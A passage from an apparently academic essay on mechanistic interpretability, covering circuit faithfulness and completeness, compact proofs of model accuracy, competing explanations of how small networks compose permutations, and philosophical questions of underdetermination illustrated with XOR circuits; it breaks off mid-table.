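- Minimality: every part matters. For each part *v*, there is some set *K* of other parts such that, once *K* is gone, removing *v* as well makes a large difference to the circuit's performance.

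Completeness tests whether a circuit leaves out redundant pathways. When either of two pathways can do the task alone, a circuit containing only one is faithful but incomplete, because removing that pathway disables the circuit but not the model. A circuit containing both is complete and also minimal, because once one pathway is removed, every part of the other is essential.

GPT-2 small's performance on the task, *F*(*M*), was 3.56, and the circuit came within 0.46 of it, or 87%. A simpler circuit came within 0.1, even though it left out several heads, including backups that take over when researchers remove the main ones. Faithfulness alone would therefore have favoured the simpler circuit, but removing random sets of parts showed that it was incomplete.

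The full circuit passed that test, but when Wang and colleagues searched for the most damaging sets, they found some for which the circuit and the model differed by up to 3.09, or 87% of the model's original score. A circuit with 30 parts has over a billion possible sets, which is too many to check, so a circuit that has passed so far may still be incomplete.

The three criteria can conflict. Suppose 100 parts each contribute 1% of a behaviour, regardless of what the others do. A faithful circuit must include most of them, but none qualifies if minimality requires each part to make a difference of at least 5%. In GPT-2 small, Wang and colleagues accepted parts that changed the score by as little as 1%. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) warns that a faithful circuit can be too large for anyone to understand.

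Minimality conflicts more sharply with completeness if "minimal" means the smallest circuit that can do the job, which is what Gao and colleagues looked for in their study of quotation marks. If either of two pathways is sufficient, the smallest faithful circuit contains only one of them, while the complete circuit contains both. We can't use size to decide which pathway to keep, either. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* shows that if swapping the pathways leaves the model unchanged, we can't choose between them using any preference that treats them alike.

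### Using an explanation to prove something

A compact proof tests an explanation by using it to guarantee how well the network performs. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tried this on 151 small transformers that read four numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. The models were right 99.92% of the time on average.

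Each model has a single attention head, which gives larger numbers more weight and copies whatever it attends to. Raising a number by 1 multiplies its weight by about 3.4, so 43 gets about 41 times as much weight as 40. Gross and colleagues turned this explanation into proofs as follows:

1. They chose a claim to prove, that the model's accuracy over all possible inputs is at least *b*.
2. They used the explanation to write a program that calculates *b* from the weights, without running the model on every input.
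3. Wherever the explanation left something out, the program assumed whatever would hurt accuracy most.
4. They proved that the program's answer can never exceed the true accuracy, whatever the weights are.
5. They ran the program on each trained model and recorded *b* and the number of arithmetic operations.

A wrong explanation can't produce a false guarantee, because the proof in step 4 holds for any weights. It produces a low *b* instead.

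The simplest proof runs the model on all 64⁴ inputs, about 17 million, and uses no explanation. A shorter proof uses the facts that the head outputs a weighted average and that the order of the numbers hardly matters, so it checks only lists with at most three different numbers. For the list 5, 9, 20, 12, these include 5, 5, 20, 12 and 9, 9, 20, 12, which keep the largest number and the last one. If the model gets all such lists right, it must also get the original right. Even shorter proofs use the finding that attention depends on a number's size to treat all sufficiently small numbers as one worst case.

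| Proof | Operations, roughly | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Check lists with at most three different numbers | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Also group the small numbers together | 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, without one algebraic trick | 2 million | 34.9% |

Proofs that used more of the explanation were shorter but guaranteed less, because the explanation simplifies the model. Gross and colleagues also compared proofs of the same length across models. The guarantee tended to be stronger where their simplified account of attention was closer to the model's real weights, which suggests that the strength of the guarantee reflects how faithful the explanation is.

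But a low guarantee doesn't always mean a bad explanation. The last two proofs in the table leave about the same amount of the model unexplained, yet one guarantees twice as much as the other. The trick matters when two quantities depend on the same variable, because without it the program takes the worst case for each quantity separately, even if no single value of the variable could produce both. So the guarantee depends partly on how skilfully a researcher turns the explanation into algebra.

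Large networks are much harder because the worst cases build up. Suppose each layer can at most multiply an incoming error by *K*, and the explanation adds an error *d* of its own. The largest possible error after layer *l* is then

*eₗ* = *K eₗ*₋₁ + *d*.

If *K* is 2 and *d* is 0.001, the bound passes 1 after ten layers and 1,000 after twenty. The real errors might mostly cancel out, but the proof can't use this without an explanation of why they do. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation. If they are right, even a true account of a large network may not yield a useful guarantee of this kind. They suggest that typical-case arguments might work better than worst-case ones.

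Having to write each proof by hand is another obstacle. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) describes a way to generate proofs from a crosscoder, which is like a sparse autoencoder but uses one dictionary for several layers. The bounds were informative for a single layer of neurons, but the errors were too large to guarantee anything about a whole language model, even a small one that writes children's stories. For small networks that combine group elements, researchers wrote the proofs by hand, and a more detailed explanation gave a tighter guarantee with a proof of the same length.

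The crosscoder method's errors have proved useful. Many of them arise when several features affect the same neuron. When training penalised this overlap, keeping only the strongest feature at each neuron preserved about 60% of the layer's performance, compared with 10% for an ordinary crosscoder.

### How four methods score

Ayonrinde and Jaburi use their framework to rate four methods. The simplest is clustering, which sorts inputs or activations into groups and predicts that the model will treat each member of a group like a typical member.

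| Method | Main strengths | Main weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
| Clustering | Testable, and as simple as the researcher wants, since they choose the number of groups | Gives no causal mechanism, is usually inaccurate for complex models, and may fail on new data |
| Sparse autoencoders | Testable on new data, and one dictionary covers all of a layer's activations | Some features barely affect the output, and researchers can keep enlarging the dictionary without a clear reason |
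| Circuits | Describe causes, and researchers can test them by intervening | Each circuit usually covers one task, and no general laws predict which circuits a network will contain |
| Compact proofs | Measure accuracy and simplicity together, and generally need a precise causal explanation to succeed | Nobody knows how to scale them to large models |

Some researchers consider compact proofs promising because they take many explanatory virtues into account. But compact proofs evaluate explanations that researchers have found by other methods, so they cannot replace the search for circuits.

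Ayonrinde and Jaburi rated the methods by their own judgement, using a three-level rubric. The ratings cover which virtues each method encourages, so a method can score badly and still produce true explanations. For example, an account of how a model closes quotation marks is no less likely to be true if it doesn't also cover brackets. The ratings are more useful for deciding what to work on next, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi recommend looking for mechanisms that explain several tasks at once.

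### Matching the claim to the evidence

An explanation can have many virtues and still go beyond its evidence. Joshi and colleagues propose that researchers match each claim to a rung of Pearl's ladder of causation: association, intervention or counterfactual. Researchers should specify the quantity that would answer the question, the interventions that would reveal it, and the rival answers that the evidence leaves open.

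| Kind of evidence | What it supports | What it does not support |
|---|---|---|
| Association: a feature's label predicts which new texts will activate it | The label separates texts that activate the feature from texts that don't | The model uses the feature to represent that concept |
| Intervention: removing a circuit changes the model's behaviour on the tested prompts | Removing the circuit has this effect, on average, on such prompts | This is the only circuit that can produce the behaviour |
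| Counterfactual: on one particular prompt, a different activation would have changed the answer | The activation made a difference on that prompt | It would make the same difference on other prompts |

An intervention can show that changing some components is sufficient to alter the output without showing that those components are necessary. Joshi and colleagues suggest testing both whether the components can restore a behaviour and whether disrupting them destroys it.

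The rule adds something the virtues leave out, because the formula for fruitfulness treats all new data alike. A label could score well by predicting thousands of new activations, even if no one had ever intervened on the feature. Those correct predictions would support the label as a description of when the feature is active, but not as an account of what the feature does.

Joshi and colleagues think counterfactual claims are very hard to verify in practice. That seems too pessimistic when the claim is about a particular activation, because a researcher can rerun the prompt with only that activation changed. Their view is more plausible when the claim is about a concept. To find out what a model would have done if it had not classified a request as harmful, a researcher must know which activations represent that classification and which others to hold fixed.

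### Signs of truth or of convenience

Ayonrinde and Jaburi refer to Schindler for a defence of the idea that many of the virtues are signs of truth. In *Theoretical Virtues in Science* (2018), Schindler argues that a false theory might happen to be accurate or simple, but it would be a strange coincidence for it to have all the main virtues at once.

Van Fraassen disagreed in *The Scientific Image*. He accepted that a theory must be consistent and fit what we can observe, but he saw simplicity and explanatory power as reasons to use a theory, not to believe it. He thought we have no grounds for assuming that the world is more likely to be simple than complicated.

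Precision is also hard for the realist to defend as a criterion, because a more precise claim can't be more probable than the vaguer claim it implies. "The model copies the type of the opening mark using this particular head" can be true only if "The model copies the type of the opening mark" is true as well. Realists can reply that a precise explanation makes riskier predictions, so it gains more support when they come true.

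There is a good practical argument for simplicity. A curve with as many adjustable parameters as data points can fit every point perfectly but predict the next one badly, so people have a reason to expect better predictions from a simpler curve. A constructive empiricist can accept that without believing that the simpler curve describes what produced the data.

Realists also argue that if a network can generalise only by finding some compact structure, a simple explanation is more likely to match it. This is plausible as a general tendency, but we can't infer from it how simple any particular mechanism is. In GPT-2 small, the simpler circuit was faithful on the original task but left out heads that the model could use as backups, so someone who always chose the simplest faithful circuit would have been wrong about the model.

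Researchers could use networks whose mechanisms they already know to test how well explanatory virtues, such as simplicity, predict which explanation is correct. They could write several rival explanations of each network, rank them by each virtue, and count how often the top-ranked one is correct. Networks compiled from RASP programs would be the easiest to use, but they would make simplicity seem more reliable than it is, because people write those programs and tend to keep them short. A fair test would need trained networks whose mechanisms researchers had established without using simplicity to choose between explanations.

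## Three explanations of how small networks combine group elements

Researchers have proposed three rival explanations of how small neural networks trained to combine permutations do so. The first two contradicted each other, though each passed the tests run by the researchers who proposed it. The third kept parts of both. The disagreement wasn't due to missing data, since these networks have a single hidden layer and researchers can run them on every possible input. The first explanation grew out of an earlier one about addition, which is easier to follow.

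### Addition on a circle

In modular addition with modulus 5, the only numbers are 0 to 4, and 2 + 4 is 1, because 6 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 5. In 2023, Nanda and colleagues trained a small transformer to add with modulus 113 and proposed that it uses trigonometry. Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, restate the algorithm, which has three steps for inputs *a* and *b* and modulus *n*:

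1. Place each input on a circle, so that *a* becomes cos(2π*a*/*n*) and sin(2π*a*/*n*), and likewise for *b*.
2. Combine these values to get the cosine and sine of 2π(*a* + *b*)/*n*.
3. Give each possible answer *c* the score cos(2π(*a* + *b* − *c*)/*n*), which is highest when *c* is the right answer.

With modulus 5, neighbouring numbers are 72° apart, so 2 is at 144° and 4 is at 288°. Step 2 can use the rule cos(*x* + *y*) = cos *x* cos *y* − sin *x* sin *y*, which gives (−0.809 × 0.309) − (0.588 × −0.951) = 0.309. This is the cosine of 72°, the angle for 1. The network can also repeat the calculation at a second frequency, with neighbouring numbers 144° apart, and add the scores.

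| Possible answer | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score at frequency 1 | 0.31 | 1.00 | 0.31 | −0.81 | −0.81 |
| Score at frequency 2 | −0.81 | 1.00 | −0.81 | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| Total | −0.50 | 2.00 | −0.50 | −0.50 | −0.50 |

Extra frequencies matter more when the modulus is large. With modulus 113 and one frequency, the right answer scores 1 and the nearest wrong answers score 0.998. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) reports that Nanda and colleagues found between three and eight frequencies in their networks and supported the explanation with ablations.

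### Clocks and pizzas

Later in 2023, Zhong and colleagues claimed in *The Clock and the Pizza* that some networks carry out the middle step differently. They called Nanda and colleagues' version the clock and the other version the pizza. In a clock, the attention layer outputs the point at the sum of the two angles, which requires multiplying the inputs' coordinates. In a pizza, it only averages the two points.

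The average of the points for 2 and 4 lies at 216°, a distance of 0.31 from the centre. Doubling 216° gives 432°, a full turn plus 72°, so the later layers can still recover the answer 1. The inputs 3 and 3 also add up to 1, and their average lies in the same direction but at a distance of 1. The pizza algorithm's signal is therefore weaker when the inputs are far apart on the circle, and Zhong and colleagues used this to distinguish it from the clock algorithm. They reported pizzas in transformers with fixed attention, clocks in transformers that learned their attention, and sometimes both in one network.

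McCracken and colleagues argue that clocks and pizzas are two ways of carrying out the same, more abstract algorithm. They model it on the Chinese remainder theorem, which recovers a number from its remainders. If a number below 91 leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13, it must be 10. Each remainder narrows the answer to a set of evenly spaced numbers, and only 10 is in both sets. A prime modulus such as 113 has no such sets. They propose that each neuron instead responds to a run of neighbouring numbers on the circle for its frequency, and that several frequencies together leave one answer. They prove that the number of frequencies needed for a comfortable margin grows only with the logarithm of the modulus.

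This may be a correct description of all these networks, but it doesn't settle whether clocks and pizzas differ in the way Zhong and colleagues claimed, because it leaves out the step on which they differ. Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, address that step and conclude that the clock does not occur naturally in practice. They model the input to a first-layer neuron as

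cos(*θₐ* + *φ*) + cos(*θ_b* + *φ*′),

where *θₐ* and *θ_b* are the inputs' angles and *φ* and *φ*′ are shifts learned in training. If the shifts are equal, this expands to

(cos *θₐ* + cos *θ_b*) cos *φ* − (sin *θₐ* + sin *θ_b*) sin *φ*.

The neuron then depends on the inputs only through the sum of the two points, as in the pizza explanation. Across hundreds of trained networks, the shifts usually matched closely in both kinds of transformer. The estimates of the shifts assume that the formula for the neuron is right, so they are weaker evidence than they look. But Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues also downloaded one of Zhong and colleagues' own "clock" networks. They found that, in a group of its first-layer neurons that shared a frequency, over 99% of the variation in the neurons' inputs lay in two dimensions and formed the pizza's disc.

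If they are right, the attention layer does not multiply anything, and the neurons have to produce the angle sum. Neurons that square their inputs could do this, because (cos *x* + cos *y*)² contains 2 cos *x* cos *y*, which equals cos(*x* + *y*) + cos(*x* − *y*). Squaring a pizza's sum therefore produces the quantity a clock computes, along with other terms.

The other terms also raise the scores of some wrong answers. He, Wang and colleagues (2026) analyse very wide networks of this kind in *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition*. Apart from a constant and an overall scale, such a network approximately adds 2 to the score of the right answer, 1 to the score of *a* + *a* and 1 to the score of *b* + *b*. For 2 + 4 with modulus 5, the right answer, 1, gets 2, while 4 (from 2 + 2) and 3 (from 4 + 4) get 1 each. The three-step algorithm as stated above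 does not predict these secondary peaks.

### The claim that the network multiplies matrices

The numbers 0 to 4 form a group under addition modulo 5. A group is a set with a rule for combining any two members into a member of the set. One member, the identity, changes nothing when combined with another, and every member has an inverse that undoes it. How we bracket a longer combination doesn't affect the result. The group S5 consists of the 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 120 ways to rearrange five objects. We combine two rearrangements, or permutations, by doing one after the other. The product *ab* means doing *b* and then *a*, and *ba* is often a different permutation.

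Chughtai and colleagues trained networks to take two members of S5 and output their product. Their explanation uses representations. A representation *ρ* assigns a matrix to each member of a group so that multiplying the matrices matches combining the members: *ρ*(*a*)*ρ*(*b*) = *ρ*(*ab*). An irreducible representation is one that does not split into smaller ones. According to Chughtai and colleagues, the network works in three steps:

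1. It looks up the matrices *ρ*(*a*) and *ρ*(*b*).
2. Its hidden layer multiplies them to get *ρ*(*ab*).
3. It scores each possible answer *c* by the trace of *ρ*(*ab*)*ρ*(*c*⁻¹), where *c*⁻¹ is the inverse of *c* and the trace is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries.

If *c* is right, the product in step 3 is the identity matrix, which has the largest possible trace. For modular addition, the matrices are rotations and the trace is 2 cos(2π(*a* + *b* − *c*)/*n*) at the lowest frequency, so Nanda and colleagues' algorithm is a special case.

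We can write a permutation of five objects as a 5 × 5 matrix with a 1 in column *i* and row *j* if it sends *i* to *j*, and zeros elsewhere. The trace in step 3 is then the number of objects that *ab* and *c* send to the same place. The "standard" representation of S5 uses 4 × 4 matrices, and its trace is this number minus one. The right answer therefore scores 4, and an answer that sends two of the five objects to the right place scores 1. The "sign" representation uses a single number, which is 1 if the permutation consists of an even number of swaps and −1 for an odd number.

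Chughtai and colleagues studied one network closely and gave four kinds of evidence:

- The network's scores followed the traces of the sign and standard representations, which together accounted for 84.8% of the variation in the scores.
- The weights that encode each input could have varied in up to 120 dimensions but used only 17, which is 16 for the entries of a 4 × 4 matrix and one for the sign.
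- Of the 128 neurons, 119 worked with the standard representation, 7 worked with the sign and 2 were always off. Chughtai and colleagues could read the matrix *ρ*(*ab*) out of the neurons almost exactly.
- Removing the part of the neurons' activity that corresponded to the standard *ρ*(*ab*) raised the network's loss, a measure of its error, from about 0.000002 to 7.55. Guessing at random would give about 4.8. Removing the parts that the explanation treated as noise did no harm and often helped.

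Networks trained on seven groups showed a similar pattern. The evidence is good by the field's usual standards, since it includes interventions as well as correlations. However, the explanation shows how the hidden layer could do the multiplication only for the sign representation, where each matrix is a single number.

### The claim that the network tracks cosets

In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2024) repeated the experiment with the same architecture and reached a different conclusion. They argue that the network computes which sets of permutations contain the product, without multiplying any matrices.

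A subgroup is a part of a group that is itself a group, such as the permutations that leave object 1 in place. Combining every member of a subgroup with one fixed permutation gives a coset. The group S3, which consists of the six permutations of three objects, shows how cosets can identify a product. We can write each permutation as a list of where it sends objects 1, 2 and 3. The permutations that leave 1 in place are 123 and 132. This subgroup has two other cosets, one containing 213 and 231, which send 1 to 2, and one containing 312 and 321, which send 1 to 3. Another subgroup has a coset containing 132 and 231, the permutations that send 2 to 3. If the product of two permutations leaves 1 in place and sends 2 to 3, it must be 132, the only permutation in both cosets.

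The network still has to determine whether *ab* is in a coset. The product *ab* sends 1 to 2 exactly when *b* sends 1 to the object that *a* sends to 2. A neuron can compare these two objects by assigning the numbers −2, 0 and 2 to objects 1, 2 and 3. It starts with the number for the object that *a* sends to 2 and subtracts the number for the object that *b* sends 1 to. The result is zero if they match. For example, if *a* is 213 and *b* is 231, their product is 132.

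| Coset | Number from *a* | Number from *b*, subtracted | Result | Answers ruled out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 goes to 2 | −2 | 0 | −2 | 213, 231 |
| 1 goes to 3 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 312, 321 |
| 2 goes to 2 | −2 | 2 | −4 | 123, 321 |

Only 132 remains. When a neuron's activation indicates that the product is outside a coset, the output weights lower the scores of that coset's members. ReLU replaces negative values with zero, so a neuron for the first or third coset would be inactive here even though the product is outside that coset. Stander and colleagues suggest that other neurons, such as ones with the signs reversed, make up for this lost information.

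This account fits most of the evidence for matrix multiplication. Two permutations of five objects share one coset of the form "*i* goes to *j*" for each object they send to the same place, so the number of shared cosets equals the trace of the 5 × 5 matrix. Each of the 25 cosets also corresponds to an entry of that matrix, since the entry in column *i* and row *j* is 1 exactly when the permutation belongs to the coset "*i* goes to *j*". Someone who looks for the matrix of *ab* in a network that tracks these cosets may therefore find it, even though the network never multiplied two matrices. Stander and colleagues looked for a lookup table of matrices in the weights and for matrix multiplication in the hidden layer, and found neither, except for the sign.

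They also had evidence of their own from 128 networks trained on S5 and 100 trained on S6, the permutations of six objects. Over 99% of the neurons varied less within the cosets of some subgroup than they did overall, and most of those hardly varied within a coset at all. Removing the neurons that did not fit this pattern left the accuracy unchanged in 126 of the 128 S5 networks. Stander and colleagues then tested several interventions on the S5 networks:

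| Intervention | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Swap the weights for the two inputs | 1% |
| Reverse the sign of one input's contribution | 0% |
| Reverse the signs of both contributions | 100% |
| Replace ReLU with the absolute value, which makes negative numbers positive | 100% |

The last change also reduced the average loss from about two millionths to less than a trillionth. The matrix account gives no reason to expect this drop, but it makes sense under the coset account, because the absolute value is zero only when the two contributions match.

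### A third account and its test on 100 networks

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks*, trained 100 more networks on S5. In every network they examined, each neuron used a single irreducible representation, as Chughtai and colleagues had found, and was nearly constant on cosets, as Stander and colleagues had found. But neither observation explains how the neurons work together.

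For example, the coset account requires the two contributions to cancel when the product is in the coset, and many sets of numbers meet this condition. If a neuron gave objects 1, 2 and 3 the numbers −2, 0 and 0.01, the contributions would also nearly cancel for some products outside the coset, so we could not expect the network to work well.

Wu and colleagues fill this gap by also claiming that all neurons in a circuit use the same set of numbers, and that the circuit has a neuron for every pair of an object and a destination. The numbers come from what they call a *ρ*-set, a few vectors that the representation only permutes. An object's number is the position of its vector along one fixed direction. For S3, the vectors point to the corners of a triangle, and for the standard representation of S5, there are five, evenly spaced in four dimensions.

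Let *v*(*k*) be the number for object *k*, and let *a*⁻¹(*j*) be the object that *a* sends to *j*. For S3, Wu and colleagues' formula then gives each possible answer *c* the score

−Σᵢ ReLU(*v*(*a*⁻¹(*c*(*i*))) − *v*(*b*(*i*))),

apart from a constant that is the same for every answer. With the same *a*, *b* and numbers as before, the scores are:

| Possible answer | 132 | 231 | 312 | 123 | 213 | 321 |
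|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0 | −2 | −2 | −4 | −4 | −4 |

Using the same numbers throughout makes the extra neurons with reversed signs unnecessary. For any answer, the differences inside the formula add up to zero, because each object's number is added once and subtracted once. A wrong answer has some nonzero differences, so at least one must be positive, and ReLU leaves it unchanged. The formula also accounts for two of Stander and colleagues' results. The positive and negative differences have the same total size, so reversing both signs changes nothing, and taking absolute values doubles every gap between the right answer and a wrong one.

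In the ideal circuit, a score depends only on how *c* differs from the right answer, so every pair of inputs in S3 gives the same six scores in some order. One pair is therefore enough to check the ideal circuit. That leaves showing that the trained network is close enough to the ideal circuit to give the same answers.

Wu and colleagues used this to turn their explanation into a compact proof of the network's accuracy, and they built another proof from the coset account.

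| Basis of the guarantee | Average guaranteed accuracy | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Running every input | 100% | 2.20 seconds |
| The coset account | 0% | not given |
| The *ρ*-set account, all 100 networks | 50.4% | 0.75 seconds |
| The *ρ*-set account, the 55 networks with no visible departure from it | 91.7% | not given |

The guarantee averaged 50.4% because it was close to 100% for about half the networks and zero for most of the others. Among the failures, Wu and colleagues found networks whose neurons did not share one set of numbers, and networks in which some pairs had no neuron. The networks without shared numbers also had higher losses and larger weights, which suggests that training had stopped at a poorer solution. So nobody has a full explanation for roughly half the networks, even though all of them fit the patterns that the first two teams described.

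The zero for the coset account means that Wu and colleagues could not derive a guarantee from the account as it stood. The account may still be true, and they concede that some of their worst-case assumptions may have been harsher than necessary.

Wu and colleagues also cast doubt on the evidence from interventions. When they repeated Stander and colleagues' interventions on a network for which the coset account could not be true, the results went in the same direction as the originals. This shows that a wrong explanation can pass such a test, though one network is not enough to estimate how often that happens. Wu and colleagues conclude that failing an intervention test can be strong evidence against an explanation, while passing is weaker evidence for it. They conclude the reverse for accuracy guarantees, where success can be strong evidence for an explanation and failure is weaker evidence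 against it.

The third account also solves a puzzle that Chughtai and colleagues reported. S5 has two representations with 4 × 4 matrices, but networks learn the standard one much more often than the other. The smallest *ρ*-set has 5 vectors for the standard representation and 10 for the other, so complete circuits need 5² = 25 and 10² = 100 neurons respectively.

### Which claims survived

Later work kept some of the first account's claims and dropped another. This makes the account a good test of selective realism, the view that a successful prediction supports only the claims needed to derive it.

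| Claim in the first account | Result it was needed to predict | What happened to the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Each neuron works with one irreducible representation | The input weights use only 17 dimensions | It held in every network that Wu and colleagues examined |
| The scores follow the traces | Two traces account for most of the variation in the scores | It survived as an approximation, which both later accounts explain |
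| The hidden layer multiplies matrices | None of the main results | Stander and colleagues found no sign of it beyond the sign representation, and Wu and colleagues replaced it |

Removing the activity that corresponded to *ρ*(*ab*) ruined the network's performance, which indicates that the network used information about the product in that form. This result does not support the third claim, because it would be the same however the network had obtained the information.

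The match between scores and traces is not evidence of matrix multiplication either. In the S3 example, the trace for the standard representation is 2 for the right answer, 0 for the three answers that get one object right, and −1 for the other two. These values account for exactly 80% of the variation in the six scores, although the circuit never multiplies two matrices. The 84.8% that Chughtai and colleagues found is therefore close to what a circuit of the third kind might produce.

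So selective realism gives the right answer about the first account, and researchers could have reached it in 2023, without knowing which claims would last, by asking whether each result would still follow if the hidden layer got *ρ*(*ab*) in some other way. This is only one case, though, and the method is less useful for the coset account. The observation about cosets was correct, but the account left out how the neurons' numbers were related, which was its main fault. Checking which claims a prediction needs can show that a stated claim is unsupported, but it would not have revealed this omission.

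Later mathematical work supports the claim about representations. He and colleagues prove that, in a simplified version of training, each neuron almost certainly ends up with a single irreducible representation, apart from its complex conjugate. *Sequential Group Composition* (Marchetti, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) proves that two-layer networks learn a related task one irreducible representation at a time.

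The neurons in He and colleagues' networks square the sum of their inputs. If the two inputs contribute *u* and *w*, a neuron computes (*u* + *w*)² = *u*² + 2*uw* + *w*². The middle term is a product, and matrix multiplication works by adding up products. The first account's second step, the claim that failed, may therefore be closer to the truth for these networks than for the ReLU networks it was meant to explain.

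Whether the first account explained anything before it was challenged depends on the question. According to the account, the scores follow the trace. This is approximately true, so a realist can say that in 2023, before anyone had worked out the rest, the account explained why an answer that gets three of the five objects right tends to score higher than one that gets none right. Also on this account, the hidden layer obtains the product by multiplying matrices, which seems to be false. On the realist view, the account therefore did not explain how the hidden layer obtains the product.

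Chughtai and colleagues' account was also incomplete as a how-possibly explanation. They proved that traces can be used to identify the right answer in any finite group, and that result still stands. But they did not show how a layer of ReLU neurons could multiply 4 × 4 matrices, so "multiply" was what Craver calls a filler term.

A pragmatist would judge the account by its predictions, and it correctly predicted which parts of the network could be removed without harm. It would have been less useful to someone trying to improve the network, because it gave them no reason to try replacing ReLU with the absolute value.

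## Whether a network has one correct mechanistic explanation

The dispute about permutations made progress because Wu and colleagues thought of a third account and found a test that favoured it. Researchers can't count on this, because several incompatible explanations of what happens inside a network might pass every available test. Researchers would then not know whether one of them is correct and the tests are too weak to show which, or whether the network has no single correct explanation.

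### Theories that fit the same evidence

Philosophers call it *underdetermination* when incompatible explanations fit the available evidence equally well. In *Two Dogmas of Empiricism* (1951), W. V. Quine argued that no experiment tests a hypothesis alone, because every prediction also relies on background assumptions. If the prediction fails, scientists can always keep the hypothesis and give up one of those assumptions instead. For example, if removing an attention head leaves a network's behaviour unchanged, a researcher can conclude either that the head does nothing or that another component took over its role.

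Quine later considered theories that agree about every possible observation, and noticed that some conflicts between them are only verbal. If we swap the words "electron" and "molecule" throughout physics, the new theory implies that electrons contain molecules. As worded, this contradicts the old theory, but swapping the words back removes the conflict.

Kyle Stanford's worry in *Exceeding Our Grasp* (2006) applies even without such perfect ties. Scientists choose the best of the theories they have thought of, and Stanford argues from the history of science, especially nineteenth-century theories of heredity, that they have repeatedly failed to think of alternatives that the evidence supported equally well and that later scientists accepted. In a small example from interpretability, nobody had yet suggested cosets or *ρ*-sets when Chughtai and colleagues proposed matrix multiplication, so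 their evidence could show only that their account was better than the rivals they knew about.

Statisticians have a related concept called non-identifiability. Suppose a machine multiplies its input by *a* and then multiplies the result by *b*. If it turns 1 into 6, *a* and *b* could be 2 and 3, or 1 and 6. Testing more inputs won't help, because the output depends only on the product *ab*, so *a* and *b* are non-identifiable from the outputs. Reading the value between the two steps would reveal both. Non-identifiability is therefore relative to a fixed set of criteria, and a new kind of measurement can remove it, whereas the strongest claims of underdetermination cover all possible evidence.

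*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) applies this concept to explanations of neural networks. It points out that researchers habitually write about discovering "the circuit" for a behaviour without stating the assumption that there is only one, and it asks whether the field's own criteria guarantee a unique explanation.

### Two formulas for one function

Their main example is exclusive or, usually written XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. Two formulas for it are:

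- (*A* or *B*) and not (*A* and *B*)
- (*A* and not *B*) or (*B* and not *A*)

The formulas always give the same output but reach it through different intermediate values.

| *A* | *B* | At least one | Not both | *A* only | *B* only | XOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The first formula uses the columns "at least one" and "not both", and the second uses "*A* only" and "*B* only". No test of inputs and outputs can show which formula a network follows.

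Causal abstraction compares the intermediate values of an algorithm and a network. It is a correspondence between the two in which intervening on a variable in the algorithm has the same effect as intervening on the matching part of the network. Researchers test a proposed correspondence with interchange interventions. They run the network on one input, called the source, and record the activations that are supposed to hold some variable of the algorithm. They then insert those activations into a run on another input, called the base, make the same replacement in the algorithm, and compare the two outputs.

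Interchange-intervention accuracy is the share of base and source pairs for which the outputs match. Two binary inputs give 4 × 4 = 16 pairs.

An invented network with two hidden values shows how the test works:

*h*₁ = *A* + *B*, *h*₂ = ReLU(*A* + *B* − 1), *y* = *h*₁ − 2*h*₂.

The network answers 1 if *y* is above 0.5 and 0 otherwise. Suppose *h*₁ holds "at least one" and *h*₂ holds "not both", where an *h*₂ of 0 means yes and 1 means no. On the base input 1, 1, the hidden values are 2 and 1, so *y* is 0. On the source input 0, 1, *h*₂ is 0. Copying that value into the base run raises *y* to 2, and the network answers 1. The first formula also gives 1, because "at least one" is true of the base input and "not both" is true of the source input. The outputs match for all 16 pairs of base and source inputs, whichever of the two variables we replace.

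The second formula does worse, matching the outputs for only 10 of the 16 pairs if *h*₁ holds "*A* only". No other assignment can match all 16 either, because the inputs (0, 1) and (1, 0) produce identical hidden values although they differ in "*A* only". The test can therefore distinguish two algorithms with the same truth table, at least in this network.

### Every explanation of a very small network

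Méloux and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR. The network was small enough that they could test every possible circuit. They deleted everything outside each circuit and kept the circuits that still gave perfect answers. Then, for each remaining circuit, they listed every interpretation, meaning every way to label its neurons as logic gates, such as "and" or "or", that was consistent with the neurons' activations. They found 85 perfect circuits with an average of 535.8 interpretations each, or 45,543 in total.

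They also searched in the other direction, starting with the two formulas above and looking for neurons that could hold their intermediate values. They accepted only mappings with perfect interchange-intervention accuracy and found 159, including some for each formula. The test that separated the formulas in the invented network therefore did not separate them here.

These numbers combine several kinds of disagreement. For another network of the same size, Méloux and colleagues list all 24 interpretations of one circuit. One of its neurons is most active when both inputs are 0, less active when exactly one is 1, and least active when both are 1. A researcher who draws the line between on and off below the middle value will label the neuron "not both", while one who draws it above the middle value will label it "neither". The 24 interpretations include only six ways of drawing the lines. Each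 comes in four versions, which differ only in what a gate would do with combinations of values that none of the four possible input pairs produces.

An intervention could create some of those combinations, but the circuit-first search did not intervene on intermediate values, so its enormous count is partly due to a weak test. The algorithm-first search did intervene. It tried 56 formulas for XOR in the same network, and only four had a perfect mapping. All four amount to "at least one but not both". Two of them differ only in that every intermediate value is replaced by its opposite, and the other two add a redundant check that at least one input is 1. The algorithm was therefore nearly unique in this network, but its location was not, since either of two neurons could hold "at least one".

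### Larger networks and more tasks

Méloux and colleagues repeated the searches on many networks and changed the number of neurons in each hidden layer.

| Search | Median with two neurons per layer | Median with five neurons per layer |
|---|---|---|
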